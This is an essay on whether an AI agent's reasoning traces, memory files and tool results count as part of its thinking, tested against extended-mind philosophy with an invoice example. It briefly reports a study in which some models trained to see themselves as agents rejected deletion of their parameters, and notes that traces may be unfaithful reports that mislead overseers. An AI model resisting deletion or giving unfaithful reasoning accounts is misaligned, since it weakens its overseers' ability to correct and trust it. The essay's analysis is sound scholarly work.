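# When Does Externalized Reasoning Belong to the AI Agent Doing the Reasoning?

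## What scratchpads, memory files and tool outputs are, and what is in question

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn one into an AI agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that can run programs, query databases and save files. While working toward an answer, the agent writes out intermediate steps, keeps notes from one session to the next, and receives the results of the programs it calls. *Externalized reasoning* is a general term for such material, meaning any text or data outside the model's learned parameters and internal activations (the values it computes while running) that contributes to its answer or action. People disagree about whether any of it belongs to the agent's own thinking. Philosophers have argued over the human version of this question since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked whether a forgetful man's notebook could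 be part of his memory.

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the company overpaid a supplier. In its scratchpad, the agent adds three invoices of $12,000, $18,500 and $20,000 and gets $50,500. A memory file from the previous week contains a note that the supplier gives 3% off invoices above $10,000. All three invoices qualify, so the discount is $1,515 and the company owed $48,985. The agent then queries the ledger, which returns $49,985 as the total paid, and answers that the company overpaid by $1,000. Without the discount note, the agent would have calculated an underpayment of $515.

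### How an agent generates and rereads text

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. One run of the network from input to next token is a forward pass. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, separates the stages of this process so that researchers can intervene on each one. At step *t* the network *F* takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks the next token from those scores, sometimes with a random element, and the software appends it to the history:

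scores at step *t* = *F*(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = the token selected from those scores

The cycle repeats until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit. Each forward pass adds one token to the history only when the pass ends, and the next pass starts from the longer history. When the network gets to the discount, the tokens of "50,500" are already part of its input, just as the user's question is.

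Boman points out that a model's later passes depend on the scratchpad's token history. The characters on a screen only display that history for people, so changing the tokens may change the answer, but wiping the screen won't.

Most implementations keep a cache of the values that the network computed for earlier tokens, and later passes use it, so some internal state does carry over from one token to the next. But the weights and the tokens determine those values, so software that discarded the cache could rebuild it from the history, apart from small numerical differences. A bookkeeper who loses a sheet of paper still remembers doing the sum, but if someone deletes the tokens of the sum from the history and rebuilds the cache, the network retains nothing of having added the invoices, though it can add them again.

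The history cannot grow forever, because a model's context window limits how many tokens it can use in one call. Both input and output count towards that limit, as Bolin (2026) of OpenAI notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the harness of the company's coding agent, Codex. A harness is the ordinary software around a model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent of this kind as "LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. It lists building prompts, processing answers, calling tools and managing state among the harness's jobs.

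In Codex, the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the local environment and the user's message. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and the requests are stateless, so the server does not have to remember the conversation between calls. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted and, as Bolin puts it, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". So externalized material can shape what an agent does next even when the person running the agent cannot read it.

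### Who writes each kind of material

A reasoning trace, also called a scratchpad or chain of thought, is the series of steps that the model itself writes before its answer. The software developer Ronacher points out that traces are just text. In the format of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, one marker opens the reasoning and another opens the final answer, and a parser sends the two to separate streams.

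The text users see under a label such as "thinking" often differs from the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for Claude developers, explains that the visible text is a summary written by a different model, and that the model doing the reasoning never receives it. No setting returns the raw trace, and on most recent Claude models the default is to return no readable thinking. The developer's software receives the full trace in encrypted form and sends it back unchanged with the next request. Anthropic's server then decrypts it and gives it to the model. The server ignores anything a developer types into the empty visible field. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and supplies summaries on request, but anyone who runs gpt-oss can read the raw trace.

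If the accountant in the supplier case opens the thinking panel and finds a line about adding three invoices, she is reading one model's summary of text that another model wrote. The summary is not fed back into the reasoning model, so it can't have affected how that model reached $1,000.

A trace also may not stay in the model's input after the model has answered. By default, OpenAI includes the reasoning from earlier turns in the input for its GPT-5.6 models but leaves it out for older models. Anthropic keeps it for newer Claude models and removes it for older ones. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the reasoning once the model has given a final message. If the accountant asks a follow-up question, the answer of $1,000 will still be in the conversation, but whether the written sum is still in the model's input depends on which model she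 uses.

Memory files have more varied authors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins each session with a fresh context window and loads two kinds of files. According to Anthropic, users write the files of standing instructions, while Claude writes the "auto memory", which is notes on users' corrections and preferences. The 3% note could have come from either a user or Claude.

Even "Claude writes" is shorthand. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the guide to a related feature, explains that the model requests file operations and the developer's application carries them out. For instance, the model requests a listing of a memory directory, and the application returns it as text. The model then requests one of the files, and the application returns its contents. Saving works the same way, and Anthropic suggests that the application strip out sensitive data before it stores anything, so the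 stored note may differ from the one the model composed.

A stored note also does nothing until it gets into the input, so the discount note had no effect all last week. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) formalizes this distinction by describing the state of a harness in terms of its current context, external memory, policy flags and retrieved documents. A privacy rule counts as active if it appears in the current system prompt or a retrieved document, or if the harness has set a privacy flag, but not if it is merely in storage.

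Tool output comes from the program the agent called. The model writes the query, and the ledger software supplies the $49,985. Tool outputs and memory files overlap slightly, because a memory file that the agent opens through a tool comes back in the same format as a ledger result. In the context window, the sum, the note and the ledger figure are all tokens, distinguished by where they came from.

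### Part of the deliberation, aid to it, or report of it

A text can be *part of the deliberation*. Writing "$50,500" and reading it back is then a step in working out the agent's answer, much as carrying a digit is a step in long addition. Philosophers call this relation constitutive, meaning that the text is part of the process as well as having an effect on it.

A text can be an *aid*, influencing deliberation that takes place elsewhere. The ledger figure looks like an aid at first sight, since a person who checks a bank statement does not usually think of the statement as part of their reasoning. Two things in this looser relation are usually called "coupled", which means only that one causally affects the other.

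A text can instead be a *report*, which describes the deliberation without contributing to it. The accountant's summary is a clear case, and the raw trace might be one too. A network could arrive at $50,500 within its forward passes and write the working afterwards. Boman allows that a trace's content may be wrong or causally unfaithful, and that later computation may not use it. He also says that a trace can contribute extra computational steps and a lasting record of intermediate results.

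Experiments can help tell these cases apart. Boman, who reports no results of his own, proposes giving a model the same problem with its own trace, a correct trace from outside, a slightly corrupted trace and an irrelevant trace of equal length, and comparing each answer with the one it gives without a trace. If corrupting "$50,500" never changes the answer, that is evidence that the trace is a report. If it does change the answer, the trace affected the outcome, but so could either a part of the reasoning or an aid to it. The experiment therefore leaves open which of the two the trace was, and most of the philosophical difficulty lies in that distinction.

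The roles can also overlap. Some Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls, which Anthropic describes as notes for the person watching. Although these updates are designed as reports, their full text goes back into the model's input, so later steps can rely on it.

This question matters in practice to people who oversee an AI system by reading its traces. If a trace is part of the system's deliberation, they are observing part of that process directly. If it is an aid to deliberation, they see one influence and still have to find out what the network did with it. If it is a report of deliberation, it may be false.

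### Three candidates for "the agent"

People in the field use "the agent" for different things, and the choice changes what counts as part of the agent. The phrase can refer to the network, meaning the weights and the forward passes they support. It can refer to a running instance and its context, meaning the processing in one conversation and the tokens it works on. Or it can refer to the whole system, including the harness.

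| Text in the invoice case | Network | Running instance with its context | Whole system with its harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$50,500" in the trace | Outside | Inside while it remains in the context window | Inside |
| The 3% discount note | Outside | Inside once the harness loads it | Inside, even while it sits on disk |
| The ledger figure, $49,985 | Outside | Inside once the harness appends it | Inside; whether the ledger itself is inside depends on where the harness ends |

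If the agent is the network, nothing written can be part of it, whatever experiments show, because the trace is output that returns as input. Wider definitions of the agent include written items just as automatically. If the agent is the instance with its context, the ledger figure belongs to it, but so does the user's question, which nobody would call the agent's reasoning. An item can be inside the agent's boundary and still play no part in the deliberation, as the discount note did all last week.

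Published definitions mostly fit the wide reading. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the model a "stateless inference engine" that needs a persistent scaffold, another word for the harness. It defines an agent at a given moment as the weights and the scaffold, which jointly determine its behavior. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the model, the system prompt, the code that routes tool calls, the code that extracts answers and even the program that grades them as parts of the agent. Bolin uses "our agent" for the Codex harness, so the agent is what calls the model. These definitions suit people who build and measure systems, and were never meant to settle whose thinking a scratchpad contains.

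Asking the model will not help much either, because training can change how a model thinks of itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes versions of five models trained to think of themselves as weights, as an instance or as an agent, among other things. The "agent" versions rejected deletion of their parameters in 19–70% of responses, less often than the "weights" versions in four of the five models. The paper leaves the "agent" conception out of its main results on the ground that it combines two others.

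Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat the line between agent and environment as "a design choice with real performance consequences". They borrow from the philosophical work on extended minds without committing to its stronger claims about what a mind is. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't help decide whether the written sum was the agent's reasoning, because a boundary drawn for convenience can go almost anywhere.

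Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, suggests starting from a particular behavior and asking which components produced it. He finds it odd to count the whole internet as part of a system that can search the web, but less odd to count the pages the system opened for the task. For the supplier question, his approach would include the model, the query and the ledger entries it returned, but not the rest of the ledger. This is a principled way to list what contributed to a behavior, but the list would include aids to the system as well as parts of it.

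## Thought experiments: the parity principle and Otto's notebook

The argument that a written record can be part of someone's thinking starts from a simpler case, in which people rotate shapes. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine three cases in which a person at a computer screen must judge whether a shape will fit into a socket. In the first, the person rotates the shape in her imagination. In the second, she can do the same or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is quicker. In the third, a science-fiction version, she can use either her unaided imagination or a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does.

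The implant seems as much a part of its owner's thinking as ordinary mental rotation is. The button performs the same computation, but outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that an opponent can't use this difference to exclude the button, because whether the skull marks the limit of thinking is what is in dispute.

Tetris players can already rotate pieces with a button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose work the paper cites, calculated that rotating a falling piece by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while doing it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate a piece to find out whether it fits, not only to position it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help someone think. Putting cement into a hole in a dam is a merely pragmatic action, because its purpose is to fill the hole.

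Clark and Chalmers draw from these cases what philosophers now call the parity principle. If something outside the body does a job for a person working on a task, and we would readily call the same job cognitive "were it done in the head", then the outside thing is part of that person's cognitive process. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark adds the words "for that time", so the button counts only while the player is using it to think.

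A natural objection is that people carry their brains everywhere but can leave a calculator at home. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this, since the brain is a portable package worth studying in its own right. They answer that a plug-in module for extra short-term memory would count as cognitive whenever it was plugged in, and that what matters is whether the resource is reliably available when its user needs it. Sleep and drink make brains less reliable too.

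### From processes to beliefs

Someone could accept this argument about processing and still think that beliefs are in the head, so Clark and Chalmers add another pair of cases. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, available for her to use. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

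The most common response, which Clark calls the "Otto 2-step", is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and acquired a belief about the street when he looked. Clark asks why nobody says that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. The extra belief explains nothing about Inga, who just uses her memory, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he just uses it too.

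This reply is weaker for AI agents than for Otto. Otto always has his notebook, so mentioning it in every explanation would be redundant, but the same model may run with a memory file in one deployment and without one in the next. An engineer who wants to know why an agent applied a 3% discount has to find out whether the figure came from the weights, the file or the user, so the extra step in the explanation is useful to her.

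On this account, a written record counts as a belief only under certain conditions. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of how Otto uses his notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds. The information is also there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement, they say, "certainly play a crucial role". By these standards, Clark excludes a book in his home library and mobile access to Google, whose results people do not automatically endorse.

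### The three records in the invoice example

The written subtotal of $50,500 is closer to the rotated Tetris piece than to the notebook. The model writes it to reach the answer and uses it almost at once. If a bookkeeper held the subtotal in mind while she worked out the discount, we would call it part of her calculation. By the parity principle, the written subtotal is also part of the model's calculation, provided the model actually uses it.

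The 3% note is the counterpart of Otto's entry, and how well it meets the conditions depends a good deal on the harness. Claude Code puts the note in the model's input whether or not the model looks for it, whereas with Anthropic's memory tool the model has to request the file. A model that sometimes answers supplier questions without requesting the file resembles a person who says "I don't know" without opening his diary, and Clark and Chalmers say that such a diary counts less clearly as part of his beliefs. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), a paper on agent memory, separates the same conditions into those that depend on retrieval speed and those that depend on how a developer wires the loop, and it places endorsement in the second group.

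Experiments can determine whether a model endorses such a note automatically. Whether it endorsed the note in the past depends on who wrote it. If a user typed it, the model never endorsed it. If Claude wrote it last week after a correction, the same weights may be processing it now, but that conversation is over. Claude's note therefore meets the past-endorsement condition only if "the agent" means something that outlasts a single conversation.

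The ledger at first resembles a guidebook that Otto consults once, which Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to treat as a belief. But if the agent's standing instructions require it to check the ledger before answering any question about payments, and it trusts the result, then the ledger is in constant use, easy to reach and automatically endorsed. The only condition for belief it still fails is that the agent endorsed the information in the past.

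Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, raises the same problem with telephone directories. Otto can always ring directory assistance, and he believes whatever the operator tells him about phone numbers. Without the past-endorsement condition, he already believes the number of everyone listed, which is absurd. Adding the condition makes the argument much less appealing, because conscious endorsement happens inside the person. If an inner act is what turns an entry into a belief, Rupert argues, it is more natural to say that the thinker inside uses the notebook as a tool. An advocate of extended minds can accept that inner acts have this special role, since the thesis is only that some parts of cognition are outside the person. But it then becomes harder to explain why the entry is a part of cognition and not a tool.

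Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who matches Otto exactly from the skin inward but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and they say he believed all along that the museum was there. We can construct a similar twin for the invoice example by keeping the model, question and ledger the same and changing one character of the memory file so that the discount rate is 2%. The discount becomes $1,010, the amount owed becomes $49,490, and a model that relies on the file reports that the company overpaid by $495 instead of $1,000. If the Twin Otto argument carries over, the two agents have different beliefs about the supplier even before the harness loads the file, when their networks are identical.

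### What "in the head" could mean for a model

We apply the parity principle to Otto's notebook by imagining the entry inside his head, next to his other memories. We know roughly what goes on in his head. For a model, it is less clear where we should imagine the external process happening.

One candidate is the forward pass. Suppose the network added the three invoices while producing a single token, and later layers used the total, which existed only as a pattern of activations, to calculate the discount. Anyone who accepts that networks calculate would call that total part of the calculation. The written "$50,500" does the same job between passes, so on this comparison it is part of the calculation too. But some problems may need more steps than a forward pass can perform. The written steps would then have no actual inner counterpart, and one would have to imagine a larger network that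 could solve the problem without writing them. The comparison can use an imaginary network, since the implant was imaginary too, but few people have firm intuitions about what belongs to such a network's thinking.

Researchers who borrow the idea tend to treat the context window as part of the head. Van Duijn and colleagues compare it to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge, and the harness's storage to a notebook. *The Library Theorem* (2026), a paper on agents that search indexed files, states that the parity principle "holds directly" for such files because they do what a larger context window would do. It adds that a model that is confident of the answer and ignores the index is not an extended system. The written subtotal needs no parity argument if the context window is part of the head, but it needs one as much as the note does if the head is only the network.

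The other candidate is inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that many people notice when they work something out. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner proposes that a language model is better understood as one component of a larger system than as a complete mind. The model would do for that system what inner speech does for people. He draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that young children talk aloud to themselves while they solve problems, later mutter, and eventually talk silently. Jean Piaget had thought such talk an immature habit that children outgrow. If Vygotsky is right, the same words can guide the same task before and after they move into the head, which is the kind of continuity the parity principle requires.

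A scratchpad has much in common with inner speech on Buckner's account. The model produces it serially, it is slower than parallel processing, and it can hold intermediate results for planning. The comparison fits less well in one of his examples, a robot system from Google called Inner Monologue. Separate programs describe the scene and report whether an action succeeded, and their sentences go into the same prompt as the language model's own. People can add sentences too. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason for the failure, the model proposed finding a lighter block. Other people don't usually write sentences into a person's inner speech. The context in the invoice example is a similar mixture, and "inner speech" describes the subtotal, which the model wrote, much better than the ledger figure.

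Even if a trace closely matched inner speech, the original question would remain open, because philosophers disagree about inner speech in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes the views that inner speech expresses thoughts, that it facilitates them, and that it is sometimes a kind of thought. These correspond fairly well to the views that a trace is a report of deliberation, an aid to it, or a part of it.

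The encyclopedia also describes an argument by Wade Munroe that is directly relevant to the subtotal. Someone doing mental arithmetic who will need a six later may silently repeat the word "six". On the theory of working memory that Munroe adopts, only the sound of the word stays in memory, and the person has to interpret it again as the number six before going on. Munroe concludes that the inner word is essential to the reasoning, not just an aid to it. A network does something similar when it processes "50,500" again in its next forward pass. So the figure could still be part of the network's reasoning even though the network has to take it back in as input.

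But a trace can be necessary without working as inner speech. Buckner discusses an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who trained models to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. On two synthetic datasets, models that could not solve the tasks without filler reached 94–100% accuracy with it. The extra tokens let the network do more computation, but nobody could read that computation from the dots. Buckner leaves open whether text in such a system counts as a step in reasoning by itself, or only when other components evaluate and control it.

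### How finely to describe a functional role

The parity principle rests on functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. A functionalist can therefore allow that a Martian without neurons has beliefs. But whether Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind depends on how much detail we use to describe the role.

Rupert describes the role of memory as experimental psychologists do, and concludes that notebooks and biological memory are different kinds of thing. In one kind of experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that the couples have divorced and remarried, and that John is now with Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than the old ones because the old associations interfere. A person who writes both lists in a notepad doesn't have this problem. People also remember a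 pair such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence connecting the two words, which is known as the generation effect. There is no reason to expect this effect when they can look up the answer. Rupert adds that one could define a generic kind of memory that covers both notebooks and biological memory, but that it would explain very little.

Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, replies that this makes human memory the standard for everything else. Two citizens can be equal before the law without the treatment of either one setting the standard for the other. Similarly, he says, we should first define what makes something cognitive without mentioning its location, and then see where cognition occurs. Clark prefers a "rather coarse notion" of the role. The user must typically trust the information, and the information must guide choice, reasoning and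 behavior in roughly the usual ways. He concedes that information stored in public space probably never works quite like information stored in the brain, but points out that the details of recall also vary from person to person and hour to hour.

Mark Sprevak argues that a coarse description has its own problem. The blog post *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013) recounts his example of an alien that stores its memories internally as ink marks. If the alien remembers, then so does a person whose diary plays the same role. Sprevak extends this reasoning to so many external objects that he takes the result as a reason to give up functionalism.

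*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* offers a functionalist way to deny that Otto's notebook entries are beliefs. Human belief may require particular relations to consciousness or deliberate judgment, while Martians have their own set of interrelated states. Otto's entries might then lack the relations needed to count as human beliefs, and they have no relations to Martian states. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham denies that the common-sense functionalism Clark relies on leads to extended minds.

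It would be strange to require a language model's memory to show the interference patterns of human memory, so the obvious alternative is to compare the note with the model's own long-term store, its weights. The difference between them is at least as great as any on Rupert's list. One keystroke changes 3% to 2% in the file and leaves everything else alone, whereas, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, only further training changes what is in the weights. Under Clark's coarser description, the note qualifies if the agent relies on it, but so does a ledger that the agent always consults and trusts. Telling the two apart requires looking at their history, which brings back past endorsement and the difficulty Rupert raised about it.

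### Whether stored beliefs are in the mind at all

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, agrees that Otto's entry is on a par with a belief stored in his brain, but concludes that neither is strictly part of his mind. In her reconstruction, the argument for the extended mind needs the premise that standing beliefs, the ones a person holds without currently thinking about them, are mental states. She rejects that premise and holds that only occurrent states, such as a thought someone is having now, are mental in the sense that matters for the self.

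Her first reason comes from Twin Otto. When he reads "51st Street", he forms an occurrent belief that the museum is there, which sends him the wrong way. If he misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would go to the right street. The entry affects what he does only by affecting what he currently thinks. The invoice twins are similar. If a researcher could hold the activations from the 3% run fixed and change only the file, the answer would stay at $1,000. But with the activations fixed, changing the weights wouldn't change the answer either. So this reasoning excludes everything the model has learned along with everything in its files. Gertler accepts the equivalent conclusion for people.

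She also supposes that Otto shares the notebook with his twin brother Ingo, who has the same illness, and that each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. They would then share the same beliefs, not just similar ones, and neither would have special access to them. Clark replies that exclusive access to one's memories may be an accident of biology, and that my memories would still be mine if science found a way for you to tap into them. AI agents routinely share memory files and weights. Many instances can load the same file at once, and they can all run on the same weights, so if sharing disqualifies the file, it also disqualifies the weights.

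Gertler's other case is Elsa, who has handed control of her beliefs to a demon she wrongly thought was virtuous. The demon is always present, and Elsa gets its messages without effort and can't help accepting them. It seems to meet the notebook conditions for being part of her mind, though surely it is an outside force. A memory file that an attacker has edited raises much the same problem. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes a tampered entry but don't answer. Clark later says that the notebook would stop counting as part of Otto's mind if he noticed the tampering and grew cautious. That suggests a planted 2% would remain among the agent's beliefs as long as the agent didn't suspect it.

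Gertler's view makes the mind very small. Clark and Chalmers had objected in advance that such a view would shrink the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" and threaten its continuity over time. Gertler replies that a person's occurrent states may belong together because they come from one organism, just as cars belong together because one factory made them, though the factory is not itself a car. For a model, the bundle would presumably be the activity within forward passes. A deliberation that runs over hundreds of passes would then be held together by weights and a token history that are not part of it.

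### What imagined cases can settle

At the decisive point in his defense of Otto, Clark tells readers to rely on their own intuitions and admits that he does not see how to argue further with anyone whose intuitions differ. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, thinks the method is at fault. He argues that parity considerations cannot support the claim that cognition extends unless we already know what makes a process cognitive, and if we do know, we can apply that knowledge directly without appealing to parity. Wheeler seems to accept the first half of this argument, since his version of parity requires an account of the cognitive at the outset.

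The cases challenge the common position that a model believes what it learned in training, but that a note it always consults and trusts could never be one of its beliefs. Someone who holds this position needs a better reason than that the note is in a file. Limiting the mind to occurrent states, as Gertler does, is consistent, but it excludes the learned beliefs too.

Clark and Chalmers could stipulate that Otto consults his notebook and trusts it, but whether a real agent consults and trusts its notes has to be tested. An engineer could easily run the twin case as an experiment on the invoice agent by editing a character in the file and asking the question again. If the answer changes from $1,000 to $495, the file affected the outcome. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two of the best-known critics of extended cognition, could accept that result and still deny that the file was part of the thinking.

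## The objection that causal coupling does not make something part of thinking

Adams and Aizawa's reason for denying it starts with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because, on Clark's view, it was coupled to the mathematician. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, say that Clark and others commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy". They describe how closely an object interacts with a thinker, then conclude that the object is part of the thinking. The full argument goes roughly like this:

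1. A thinker and an external object, such as a notebook, affect each other closely and reliably.
2. Two things can affect each other closely without either being part of the other.
3. So the close interaction does not show that the object is part of the thinking.
4. Whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. Deciding the matter therefore takes a theory of what sets cognitive processes apart, which philosophers call a mark of the cognitive.
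5. As far as the evidence shows, the processes with this mark occur in brains. They do not occur in notebooks, and they do not run across the boundary between a brain and a tool.
6. So in ordinary tool use, the object is not part of the thinking.

Many examples from biology support the second step. The neurons that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle, and their release of chemical signals is not part of the contraction. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) add that the heart's pumping affects how the kidneys filter blood, yet the filtering takes place only in the kidneys. They warn that if every causal connection made something part of cognition, cognition would spread to everything.

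They do not think the skull matters in itself. Some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and digest it before eating it, so digestion can happen outside a body, and cognition could have too. They also acknowledge that Clark and Chalmers never relied on causal connection alone, because the parity principle requires the outside process to resemble an inner one. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether that resemblance exists.

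### Two conditions for a process to be cognitive

The first condition concerns content, or what a state or symbol is about. A white flag and the word "dog" have *derived* content, because they get their meaning from social convention. The thought that the cat is on the mat has *non-derived* content, since the brain state means what it does without any convention. Adams and Aizawa hold that a cognitive process must include some non-derived content. They allow that some of its elements might lack it, such as mental counterparts of punctuation marks.

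Philosophers disagree about where non-derived content comes from. On Fred Dretske's theory, for instance, a state means that some property is present if the state's function in the system is to indicate that property. Adams and Aizawa don't commit to any such theory. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, objects that their test therefore relies on a notion that no one has satisfactorily explained.

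Clark's proposed counterexample is a mental image of two overlapping circles. People can reason with this image, even though it is only by convention that the overlap stands for what two sets have in common. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains how people came to have such images, but not what gives the images their content. If nobody had invented the car, nobody would have mental images of cars, but those images don't get their meaning by convention.

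The second condition is that the process must be of the right causal kind. Sciences often regroup things when they discover the underlying causes. Francis Bacon listed sunlight, damp hay and horse dung together as hot things, but they turned out to have no common cause. Adams and Aizawa expect the same of "memory" if the word has to cover brains, address books and strings tied around fingers. Like Rupert, they point to regularities of human memory that notebooks don't share, and they see almost no chance of finding regularities that cover people together with all their memory aids.

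Similar behavior isn't enough to meet this condition. They say a program that held a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table would not be thinking. They also deny that chess computers, which examine millions of moves where a grandmaster considers a few, do the same kind of thing as human players.

### Clark's reply, and a doubt about the whole distinction

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the pencil joke with one about a neuron in V4, a visual area of the brain, that thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to a monkey. Single neurons don't think, but they are still parts of a monkey's thinking. Both jokes are absurd because they treat a part as if it could think by itself. Clark's question is when an object becomes part of a larger cognitive system, and he agrees that only some kinds of coupling make it one, namely those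 that meet the notebook conditions.

Clark treats non-derived content in the same way. A mind may have to include some states with non-derived content, but not every part of it has to, just as a moral agent may have to be able to reason about the good of others without every part of the agent being able to. While Otto is reading his notebook, the process as a whole includes many states with non-derived content, even if the written words have none. Clark also imagines Martians who store images of written text in their heads and read them later. The text gets its meaning from convention, yet he thinks we would readily count the store as part of the Martians' minds.

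This is a good answer to the joke, but the example of the neuron and the muscle was about parts from the start. The neuron is tightly coupled to the muscle and is still not part of it. Clark therefore needs a criterion for the kind of coupling that does make something a part, and his own relies on intuitions about belief that his critics don't share. (Richard Menary looks instead at how far an object and its user work together as one system.)

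Don Ross and James Ladyman question the distinction between causing and constituting. According to a summary quoted in Aizawa's blog post *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010), they argue that mature sciences such as physics and economics do not use it. According to a commentary on their chapter, *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences* (2016), they think the question of whether cognition extends is largely terminological. In another post, Aizawa (2010) defends the distinction with an example he calls "pretty tame and unproblematic". The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but that is no reason to say that its expansion extends into the room.

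If Ross and Ladyman are right, Clark's claim that the notebook is part of Otto's thinking would be no more substantial than his critics' denial of it. The remaining question would be the causal one of whether changing the notebook changes what Otto does.

### Applying the two conditions to a reasoning trace

The "$50,500" in the supplier example has derived content, because people decided what digits and dollar signs mean, even though the model worked out the figure. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, makes the point with a simple machine that adds one to a number. Its designer represents four by writing four 1s on a tape. The machine moves along the tape and prints another 1, so the tape represents five. The machine computed the result, but five 1s mean five only because of the designer's convention.

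The network's internal states are harder to classify. When the network reads "50,500", it turns the tokens into internal values, and training determined how later layers use them. Adams and Aizawa's answer about the overlapping circles suggests that learning from text that people wrote does not by itself give these values derived content. Human conventions explain how the network came to have states that track sums and discounts, just as they explain how people came to picture overlapping circles, but by their reasoning that history does not make the content conventional.

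The network's states may still have no content. Under Dretske's theory, they might have some if training can give a state the function of indicating, say, a running total. Aizawa accepts that machines could in principle have non-derived content and thinks we should judge each case separately. Without an agreed theory, though, nobody can say whether a language model has such content.

Whether a trace meets the causal condition depends on what we compare it with. If the standard is human thinking, the forward passes may fail along with the trace, just as the chess computers did. If the standard is the network's own processing, the trace does better than most tools. Adams and Aizawa complained that tools are an open-ended assortment that work on all sorts of principles, which fairly describes the ledgers, search engines and calculators an agent might call. But the tokens in a trace all come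 from one vocabulary, and the same layers process each of them when it returns as input. The step outside the network still differs from the steps inside it, because it uses a selection rule to reduce a whole set of scores to a single token.

### If there is no cognition to extend

Adams and Aizawa imagine a future computer that multiplies 347 by 957 using exactly the same steps as a particular person. They say that unless its states have non-derived content, "the computer lacks cognition". If language models' states lack such content, their forward passes contain no cognition for a scratchpad to extend. We can then ask only whether the scratchpad is part of the model's computation.

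Adams and Aizawa have little reason to object to counting the written subtotal as part of the model's computation. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a US Navy ship, treated the whole bridge team as a computational system and described its work as cognition. Adams and Aizawa reply that he was really studying "naturally occurring computation". They also hold that when someone multiplies with pencil and paper, the computation runs through both the brain and the page, but only the portions in the brain are cognitive. So they already accept that marks on paper can be part of a computation, and the written subtotal can be part of the model's computation in the same way, as long as later passes use it.

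This is enough for some purposes. An accountant who wants to know how a wrong total got into the answer can trace the computation without deciding whether any of it counts as thinking.

### Mutual manipulability

Kaplan proposes a way to identify parts without first agreeing on a mark of the cognitive. He takes it from the philosopher Carl Craver, who in 2007 set out how neuroscientists decide what belongs to a mechanism. If Ψ is the behavior of the whole and φ is the activity of a suspected part, the two are mutually manipulable when:

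- an ideal intervention that changes φ also changes Ψ (the bottom-up direction), and
- an ideal intervention that changes Ψ also changes φ (the top-down direction).

An intervention on φ is ideal if it affects Ψ only by changing φ, and the same holds the other way round.

Kaplan illustrates the two directions with research on touch. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues vibrated the skin of monkeys and found neurons in the cortex that fired in time with the vibration. This was top-down evidence, because the researchers engaged the animals' sense of touch and observed the neurons. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys performed as well as before, which was bottom-up evidence.

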